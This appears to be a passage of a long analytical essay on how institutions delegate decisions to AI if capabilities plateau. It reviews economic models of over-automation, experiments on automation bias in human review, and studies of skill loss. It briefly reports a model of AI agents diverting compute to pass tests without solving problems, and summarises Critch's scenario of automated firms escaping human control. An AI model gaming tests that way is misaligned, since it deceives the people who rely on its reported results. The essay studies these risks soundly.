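A plateau could increase the effort that AI companies put into delegation. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that run on a home computer trail the best models by a year or less, so a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its lead. If better models were no longer possible, better integration with customers' systems would be one of the main things left to sell. A supplier to the benefits agency might connect the same model to rent records and bank statements, and add a button that approves fifty recommendations at once.

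Budget cuts can push an institution to delegate, as a cheaper rival can. An agency that loses staff, as several US federal agencies have since 2025, may delegate because too few people remain to review its cases. The $10 review is then no longer an option, so managers compare the software with a growing backlog instead.

Organisations also copy one another when they cannot tell what works, which sociologists call mimetic isomorphism. A manager can easily defend software that fails if every neighbouring agency adopted it too, but anyone who refuses it must justify the extra cost alone. Agencies can copy one another without evidence that the software saves money, and they could keep doing so long after it stopped changing. They could also copy a respected agency that publicly went back to human review.

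### Critch's production web

The researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme version of competitive pressure before economists modelled it. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, organisation or machine causes it. In the "production web" story, companies adopt software that helps managers and then let it replace them, up to the chief executive. The most automated companies make deals faster, so the others must follow or lose business. These companies come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they need nothing from outside their network. Their production eventually uses up resources that people need to survive.

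Critch calls the force behind the story a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues even if one company drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which companies take part. A manager who refuses to automate loses customers to one who automates, and the outcome for the economy is much the same.

One commenter objected that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would be just as automated and efficient, and asked where such a company would use its resources against shareholders' interests. The objection is reasonable if only shareholders matter, but the invented firm's owners gain $5 per decision while other people lose $6. An AI that faithfully serves a company's owners does not protect people who have neither a share in the company nor a claim against it.

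The later parts of the story do not fit a plateau in AI capabilities, because they require AI that can manage whole companies and factories, and the best systems of late 2026 still failed Epoch's employee standard on ordinary office tasks. The opening could happen with much weaker software, because managers would only have to believe that rivals are saving money by relying on it.

### Models in which firms automate too much

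Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled a market in which every firm automates even though it can see that automation will hurt the whole industry. Because workers are also customers, layoffs reduce spending. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings in wages but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

In a dollar version of the paper's illustration that keeps its proportions, seven identical firms pay workers $10 a task, and AI can do a task for $3, so automating it saves s = $7. A displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost $10 from another source and would have spent half of the remaining $7 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses ℓ = $3.50 in sales for each automated task. This loss is shared among N = 7 firms, so the firm that automates bears only 50 cents of it.

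Each further task is harder to integrate. Suppose that this extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the first task to k = $10 for the last. A firm then keeps automating until the extra cost cancels its remaining gain:

Share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k = (7 − 0.50) / 10 = 65%

Share that maximises the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k = (7 − 3.50) / 10 = 35%

The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points. It grows with the number of rivals and disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss in sales. Workers and owners both end up worse off than if the firms had held back. Foresight doesn't help, because 65% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

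Agreements among the firms would help only a little. If four of the seven agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would still automate 50% of their tasks, and the other three would stay at 65%. Each member would also gain by breaking the agreement, and firms can't easily observe how much their rivals have automated. A deal among a few powerful leaders, which Davidson hopes for, is more plausible than one among thousands of ordinary employers.

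Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared several policies. A universal basic income and a tax on profits leave the automated share unchanged, because neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm narrow the gap. Only a tax on each automated task closes it. In this example the tax would be $3, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals.

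In the model, AI can improve by producing more per task or by becoming cheaper. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, and the gap widens. A plateau would stop that source of pressure from growing, but cheaper AI can still spread the problem to new markets. Firms in a market start to automate only when there are more than ℓ/s of them. If AI cost $9 a task, the saving would be $1 and the threshold 3.5, so three firms in a market would automate nothing. At $3 a task, the threshold would be 0.5, so even a monopolist would automate some of the work.

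The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think lower income is more likely, because workers displaced in the past have had large, lasting falls in earnings. In their basic model, they also assume that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and they treat the harm as lost sales, not lost oversight.

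The logic may still apply to oversight where firms depend on a shared resource, such as experienced reviewers. Reviewers move between employers, so a firm that stops training juniors saves the full cost of training but bears only part of the later shortage. This extension is not in the paper, and it would need evidence that firms depend on a common pool of reviewers.

### Models in which firms and workers check too little

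Firms can also delegate and pay someone to check the results. Suppose the invented firm could buy a quick human check that catches half of all errors, for $3 a decision. The firm would then pay $6.50 per decision: $2 for the software, $3 for the check and $1.50 for the remaining errors. Other people's losses would fall to $3, bringing the total to $9.50. This is the lowest combined cost of the three arrangements, but the firm would still choose unchecked delegation because its own cost would be only $5.

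Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a general theory on this difference. In their model, firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage, but check the result only when checking costs less than a separate budget. The size of that budget depends on how much of the harm the firm must pay for. The cost of checking is

c = w × t / S,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right, and S is the stock of human experience. A spelling mistake in a letter shows up at once. A wrongly refused housing claim may take months to come to light, so it costs far more to check.

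Catalini and colleagues predict a widening gap between what AI does and what people can check, but they assume that AI keeps improving. The gap can still widen if AI stops improving, because people get the experience they need for checking from the routine work they delegate. In their model, the stock of experience settles where new practice balances forgetting. If people do half as much routine work and nothing replaces the practice, the stock eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. If AI stopped improving, the stock would level off once delegation stopped spreading. Simulated cases for trainees could make up for some of the lost practice.

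*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) comes closer to describing a plateau because the AI in its model never changes. It models a worker who can do a task personally, pass it to AI unchecked, or pass it to AI and check the output. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution.

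Suppose a task takes a worker 4 units of effort, of which the institution counts 30%, or 1.2 units. Delegating the task to AI without checking the result lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from the extra failures but saves 4 in effort, for a net gain of 2.6. The institution loses 2.6 units and saves 1.2, for a net loss of 1.4. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore delegate without checking, even if they are neither careless nor mistaken about the software. If the same worker could catch half of the AI's errors and redo those tasks, the success rate would rise to about 78%, higher than either the worker or the AI achieves alone.

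Huang and colleagues found that workers' choices about how much to delegate can change suddenly. In their basic model, a worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is normally none or all, and a small change in the worker's ability can switch it from one to the other. Managers who saw steady results for years could then lose most of their checking in a short time. Real offices would probably change less abruptly because of their habits and mixed caseloads.

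Markets can sometimes restrain misaligned AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI agents that divert computing power from useful work, for example to pass a test without solving the problem. As agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they demand fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents in the model care partly about profit, they return some computing power to useful work.

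This discipline weakens if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, because the threat of that loss makes honest work less rewarding. The market can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody measured the values. The mechanism also offers no protection against ordinary software errors, such as the agency's treatment of a missing document as fraud, because such software does not weigh profit.

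### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow and controlled delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt that competition will push institutions into rapid, careless delegation: organisations change slowly, and unreliable AI is usually bad for the business that uses it.

They argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before electric motors were much better than steam. AI faces similar obstacles, and the risk of harm slows adoption further in fields such as medicine. In the layoff model, these obstacles correspond to the integration cost k. Doubling k from $10 to $20 would cut the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group from 30 percentage points to 15.

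But electricity eventually reached nearly every factory. If AI stopped improving in 2026, a 40-year diffusion would last until 2066, and suppliers would spend much of that time reducing k. Slow diffusion gives people more time to respond, but it does not determine how much authority institutions eventually delegate.

Their commercial argument is about control, which they define broadly to include auditing, monitoring, limits on what a system may do, and ways to shut it down, as well as a person approving each output. They expect such work to grow and compare this to the way factory workers moved from physical labour to operating and supervising machines. They think regulation should strengthen the commercial incentive for control.

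The argument is sound for the errors that a company pays for. If the invented firm's own errors cost $9 a decision instead of $3, unchecked delegation would cost it $11, and it would keep its reviewers or pay for checks. But when those errors cost $3, the quick check saves the firm only $1.50 and costs $3, so the firm has no commercial reason to buy it, even though it would save other people another $3.

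Buyers also have to recognise that a product is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. They use the case to show how hard it is to make AI work in practice. The case also counts against relying on commercial incentives, because many hospitals had adopted the software before anyone published that result.

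### People who cannot take their business elsewhere

The commercial argument is weakest where the people harmed by errors did not choose the software, as with claimants at the benefits agency, job applicants screened by an employer's system, and tenants screened by a landlord's.

Unlike the firm, the benefits agency has no rival that can undercut it by charging $7, which removes one source of pressure to delegate. But it also has less reason to be careful, because claimants can't leave for a more careful agency. The layoff model's finding that a monopolist avoids excess automation doesn't apply to the agency. A monopolist holds back because losing customers reduces its revenue, but the agency's revenue comes from a finance ministry, not from the people it refuses.

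The two kinds of mistake also affect the agency's accounts differently. If the software grants a claim by mistake, money leaves the budget and an auditor may find the error. If it refuses a valid claim, the money stays in the budget, and the agency may learn of the error only if the claimant appeals. An agency under pressure to save could mistake the savings from many wrongful refusals for a success.

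Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can still hold for a public agency if other institutions penalize it for errors that harm claimants. A court can order repayment, an appeals body can return thousands of cases, and voters can punish a minister. But these penalties usually come later than the loss of a customer would, and they depend on claimants having the time and knowledge to complain.

### Where the pressure should stop

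Liability can change the firm's choice even if it covers only part of the losses. If the only options are full human review and unchecked delegation, the firm keeps its reviewers only when it must pay more than $5 of the $6 that its errors cost other people. If the $3 check is also available, the firm starts checking once it must pay more than $3 of the $6. Full liability would then lead to delegation with checks, at a total cost of $9.50, rather than a return to human review. But the firm responds to what it expects to pay. If the law covered every loss but only a third of the people harmed made claims, the firm would pay $2 a decision and keep delegating without checks.

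Customers have a reason to choose human review when they bear the losses from the cheaper service and know about them. If all $6 of the losses falls on customers, the rival's $7 service costs them $13 in total, compared with $10 for human review. Even if the rival cut its price to $5, the total would be $11. If the losses fall on strangers, customers have no such reason to avoid the cheaper service.

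Regulation can remove the advantage of the firm that delegates most. If every firm must pay for meaningful review, none can undercut the others by skipping it. The rule has to require more than a human signature, because otherwise firms would compete to provide the cheapest signature. Determining whether oversight laws achieve more than that requires evidence beyond these models.

The pressure also stops when errors cost the firm more than it saves by replacing human review. If the model costs $2 a decision to run, that happens once errors cost the firm more than $8 a decision. A frozen model could reach that point as rents and laws changed and fraudsters learned which applications it always approved. The firm would then have a commercial reason to bring reviewers back, provided it had measured the errors and could still find people able to do the work.

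## Experiments on people checking machine decisions

Economists who model delegation have to assume how well people check a machine's work. In the invented firm, for example, the $3 check caught half of all errors and never overturned a correct decision. Experiments can measure how well people check, and they suggest that reviewers often miss errors and also overturn correct decisions.

### How review can add as many errors as it removes

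Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, and an official reviews every decision. The official catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 12, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 correct decisions, which adds about 19. After review, about 31 decisions are wrong, slightly more than the 30 without review.

Overturning one correct decision in fifty sounds careful. But correct decisions outnumber errors by 32 to 1, so about half of the official's interventions are mistakes. The same official would be very useful if the system were worse:

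| System's errors in 1,000 | Errors the official misses | Errors the official adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 14 | 134 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

If e is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors the official catches, and f the share of correct decisions the official overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

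e × c > (1 − e) × f.

With c at 60% and f at 2%, the official breaks even at about 32 errors in 1,000.

The agency could do better by choosing which files to review. If 20 of the 30 errors were among 300 refusals and the official reviewed only the refusals, he or she would correct 12 errors and add about 6, leaving 24. The count also treats all errors alike. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful grant might reasonably accept 31 errors instead of 30 if most of the new ones were wrongful grants.

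### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later studied it in medicine, where they can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

In a well-known experiment recounted in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. The experiment does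 not show how often a real product would mislead radiologists, because the researchers chose the error rate.

Early trials with language models pointed to a different problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, apparently because they failed to use its good advice.

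More recent trials have tested the effect of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The half who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average. The other half, who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

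That gap averages the flawed and unflawed cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial was small. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows how much harm bad advice did compared with good advice but can't show whether ChatGPT made physicians worse overall.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. The few studies that found bias among such experts found much less of it.

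A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copied a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that physicians wrote with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison does not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it does not show how well physicians catch its mistakes.

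### Caseworkers and a chatbot of varying accuracy

Caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance are much more like the benefits agency's staff. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 of them from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, presented as a chatbot's answer. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% for the worst simulated chatbot to 100% for the best.

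Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right on average, and those with suggestions got 70%. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost zero. Caseworkers reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots.

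Caseworkers were a poor check on the chatbot, both missing its errors and rejecting correct suggestions. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, they chose the right answer about 19% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 73% when it was right. In the review example, this would mean catching 19% of errors and overturning 27% of correct decisions. Those questions were harder than average, which exaggerates the problem. But even across all 45 questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%, when they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion.

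The experiment differs from real review. These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. An official with the rulebook and enough time to read it would probably do better.

### Officials and managers who defer selectively

In experiments published in 2023, public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from an expert. In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher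 belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

The 1,345 civil servants in a third experiment did not defer more to the algorithm either, and they did not show the ethnic pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more alert. The experiments complicate the usual account of automation bias, but they do not show that officials are good reviewers, because an official who follows bad advice from machines only as often as bad advice from human experts still lets the errors through.

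Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a larger group of professionals for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They showed 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of applicants for jobs or loans and asked them to choose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of system they had.

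Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. But when either system graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more money by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A system can therefore change the pattern of decisions even when the people using it reject much of its advice.

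The payments were only a few euros, and nobody's career depended on the choices. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that review might be weaker in a real workplace, because participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

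*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but did worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

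For oversight, the average matters less than whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task, people identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

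Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

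Matching the better performer is a demanding standard, so review that falls short of it can still be useful. Still, the pattern has lasted through a large change in technology, so the difficulty does not seem specific to one generation of AI. If AI stops improving, the pattern gives some reason for optimism about tasks that people do better than AI, because the AI would not overtake its reviewers. But the reviewers would have to stay good at the task, which may depend on how much of it they still do themselves.

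### What makes reviewers better or worse

Time is the most obvious constraint on checking, but difficulty also matters. Gosciak's caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot's suggestions and 38 without, so the chatbot did not free up time for checking. An official could review 1,000 decisions in about 10 hours at 37 seconds each, but ten minutes each would take 167 hours and remove much of the saving from delegation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, health professionals defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

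The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not change that rate but made the errors larger, though there were too few switches for more than a descriptive comparison.

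*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people generally over-rely on a machine less when they decide before seeing its answer, a form of "cognitive forcing". The tumour experts followed this procedure and still abandoned some correct judgements. It also saves no work, since an official must first decide each claim unaided. The benefits agency might use it for a random sample of files, which would also show how often its officials and its software disagree.

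The error rate affects both the arithmetic and the reviewer's attention. The radiologists received wrong advice in almost a third of the later cases, and the physicians in half. An official at the benefits agency who reviewed 30 files a day would get about one with an error, usually without learning which one it was. People might become less watchful when errors are that rare. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study did not become noticeably more watchful when errors were common, but they had only 45 questions and received no feedback.

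Researchers have changed their view of whether an AI's explanations help the people using it. The 2024 review found that explanations had no significant effect on joint performance. The 2026 update found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, although this analysis was exploratory and did not isolate their effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites work that may reconcile the findings, in which explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. An official can compare the rule and the payslip behind a refusal in a minute if the agency's software quotes them, but has much less to check if the software produces a fluent paragraph about the claimant's reliability instead.

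Reviewers also respond to who will take the blame. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias. But some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, and neither when an official agrees with the system. This rule may prevent careless overrides, which caused most of the harm in the review example. It also gives a busy official a reason to approve the system's decisions, because the official can blame the software for a wrongly approved refusal but not for a mistaken override.

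An on-screen warning can help people check a machine's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

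This result suggests that poor human review can be improved, and an agency could use the same method without better AI. But the traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect mistakes that a researcher planted more reliably than mistakes that language models tend to make.

### Green's argument against relying on human review

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their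 staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

His more original argument is that requiring human review can do harm even if the reviewers do none. A promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Better work might have prevented the arrest, but the investigators had not decided to buy the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

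Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score serves a purpose only if it changes some sentences, and then it influences judges in the way that worried the court.

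The evidence for Green's first point is strong but not uniform. He acknowledges a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The bird-image results also show that reviewers can add a great deal when they are good at the task. His argument about legitimacy holds even if some reviewers succeed, because it applies whenever an agency treats having a reviewer as a substitute for evidence that the review works.

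One reply is that review provides more than accuracy. A claimant can tell a person something the form did not ask about. The Berlin research institute HIIG gives examples from lending, where an analyst can consider a temporary fall in income during parental leave, or property that could secure a loan. An official can also explain a refusal, hear an appeal and take responsibility for the outcome. These things have value even if the official corrects no more errors than they introduce, and an experiment that scores answers as right or wrong does not measure them.

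The reply is convincing for an official who has the time and authority to reopen a case, but much less so for routine sign-off. An official who spends 37 seconds on a file can explain little beyond what the software wrote, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the system's design. Green points out that appeals come only after the harm and only from people able to make them. The benefits agency might therefore protect claimants better by having officials examine fewer cases thoroughly, including all appeals, than by having them approve every file.

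Green would still let people oversee algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify using one and show by experiment that its own staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

### What short experiments miss about years of routine work

The caseworkers in Gosciak's study spent about half an hour with a simulated chatbot, and the Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes. An official who reviewed 100 files a day would see about 20,000 a year, including 600 errors at the error rate in the review example. No experiment described here comes close to that volume. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance over time.

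Officials could get better at checking decisions with long experience if the software stayed the same. They might learn, for example, that it misreads irregular wages or old tenancy agreements, and check those files first. But they would need to find out which decisions had been wrong, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked such feedback. Without that feedback, officials would mostly learn that approving a file rarely causes them trouble.

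Managers adapt too. If reviewers seldom changed a decision, the agency might double each reviewer's caseload, and an experiment with a fixed workload would not reveal that change. Use of the software can also fall, as it tended to during a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Those caseworkers could choose whether to use the chatbot, but an official whose job is to approve a system's decisions would not have that choice.

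The participants also had skills that many reviewers might lack after a long plateau. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study had about four years' experience on average, and the radiologists and physicians had trained to make diagnoses themselves.

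## Studies of skill loss among people who rely on AI

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits can leave people unprepared to supervise the machines that take over their work. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

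An operator who has only been watching a process finds it harder to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator may no longer be skilled. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. People gain a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Yet operators usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. At the benefits agency, caseworkers learned to recognise strange claims by deciding hundreds of ordinary ones. If the software takes the ordinary claims, caseworkers will still have to decide the strange ones, but without that practice.

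Bainbridge also saw that the damage could take a generation to appear. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, not an experiment. But the argument doesn't depend on machines getting better, so it applies directly if AI stops improving.

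### Three ways to lose a skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that maintained it. A trained caseworker may get worse at deciding claims after years of approving the software's decisions. A recruit who uses the software from the start may never learn to decide a claim, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling". The agency may also be left with no one who knows the work once its experienced caseworkers retire, even if their own skills never declined.

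A few weeks of practice might be enough for a rusty caseworker, but a recruit needs years of training, and an agency with no caseworkers must first find a teacher. Researchers have studied skill loss in individuals much more than in organisations.

### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill when they rely on AI comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were in a trial, the system was on some days and off others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done on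 days it was off in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Other things changed at the same time, which weakens the study. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. He doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill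 in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

Two of the study's results support this caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI in the later period, still below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that workload or patients had changed too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination also stayed the same. However, the main result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

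*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, though after adjustment their first and last rates barely differed. The trial found no significant deskilling, but the margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

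Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks, a habit they could lose once the AI is gone. A longer study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. It compared more than 4,700 examinations at one centre over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

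A temporary habit would be much easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it can still weaken oversight while the AI is in use. Doctors can check what the AI marks on the screen, but they will find a growth it misses only if they are still searching for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

### Airline pilots and refresher training

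Airlines have used autopilots for decades, so studies of pilots can show the effects of relying on automation over much longer periods. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did, which fits Bainbridge's point about experienced operators becoming inexperienced.

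In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Losing this second group of skills is more worrying for a benefits agency, because caseworkers rely almost entirely on skills like these.

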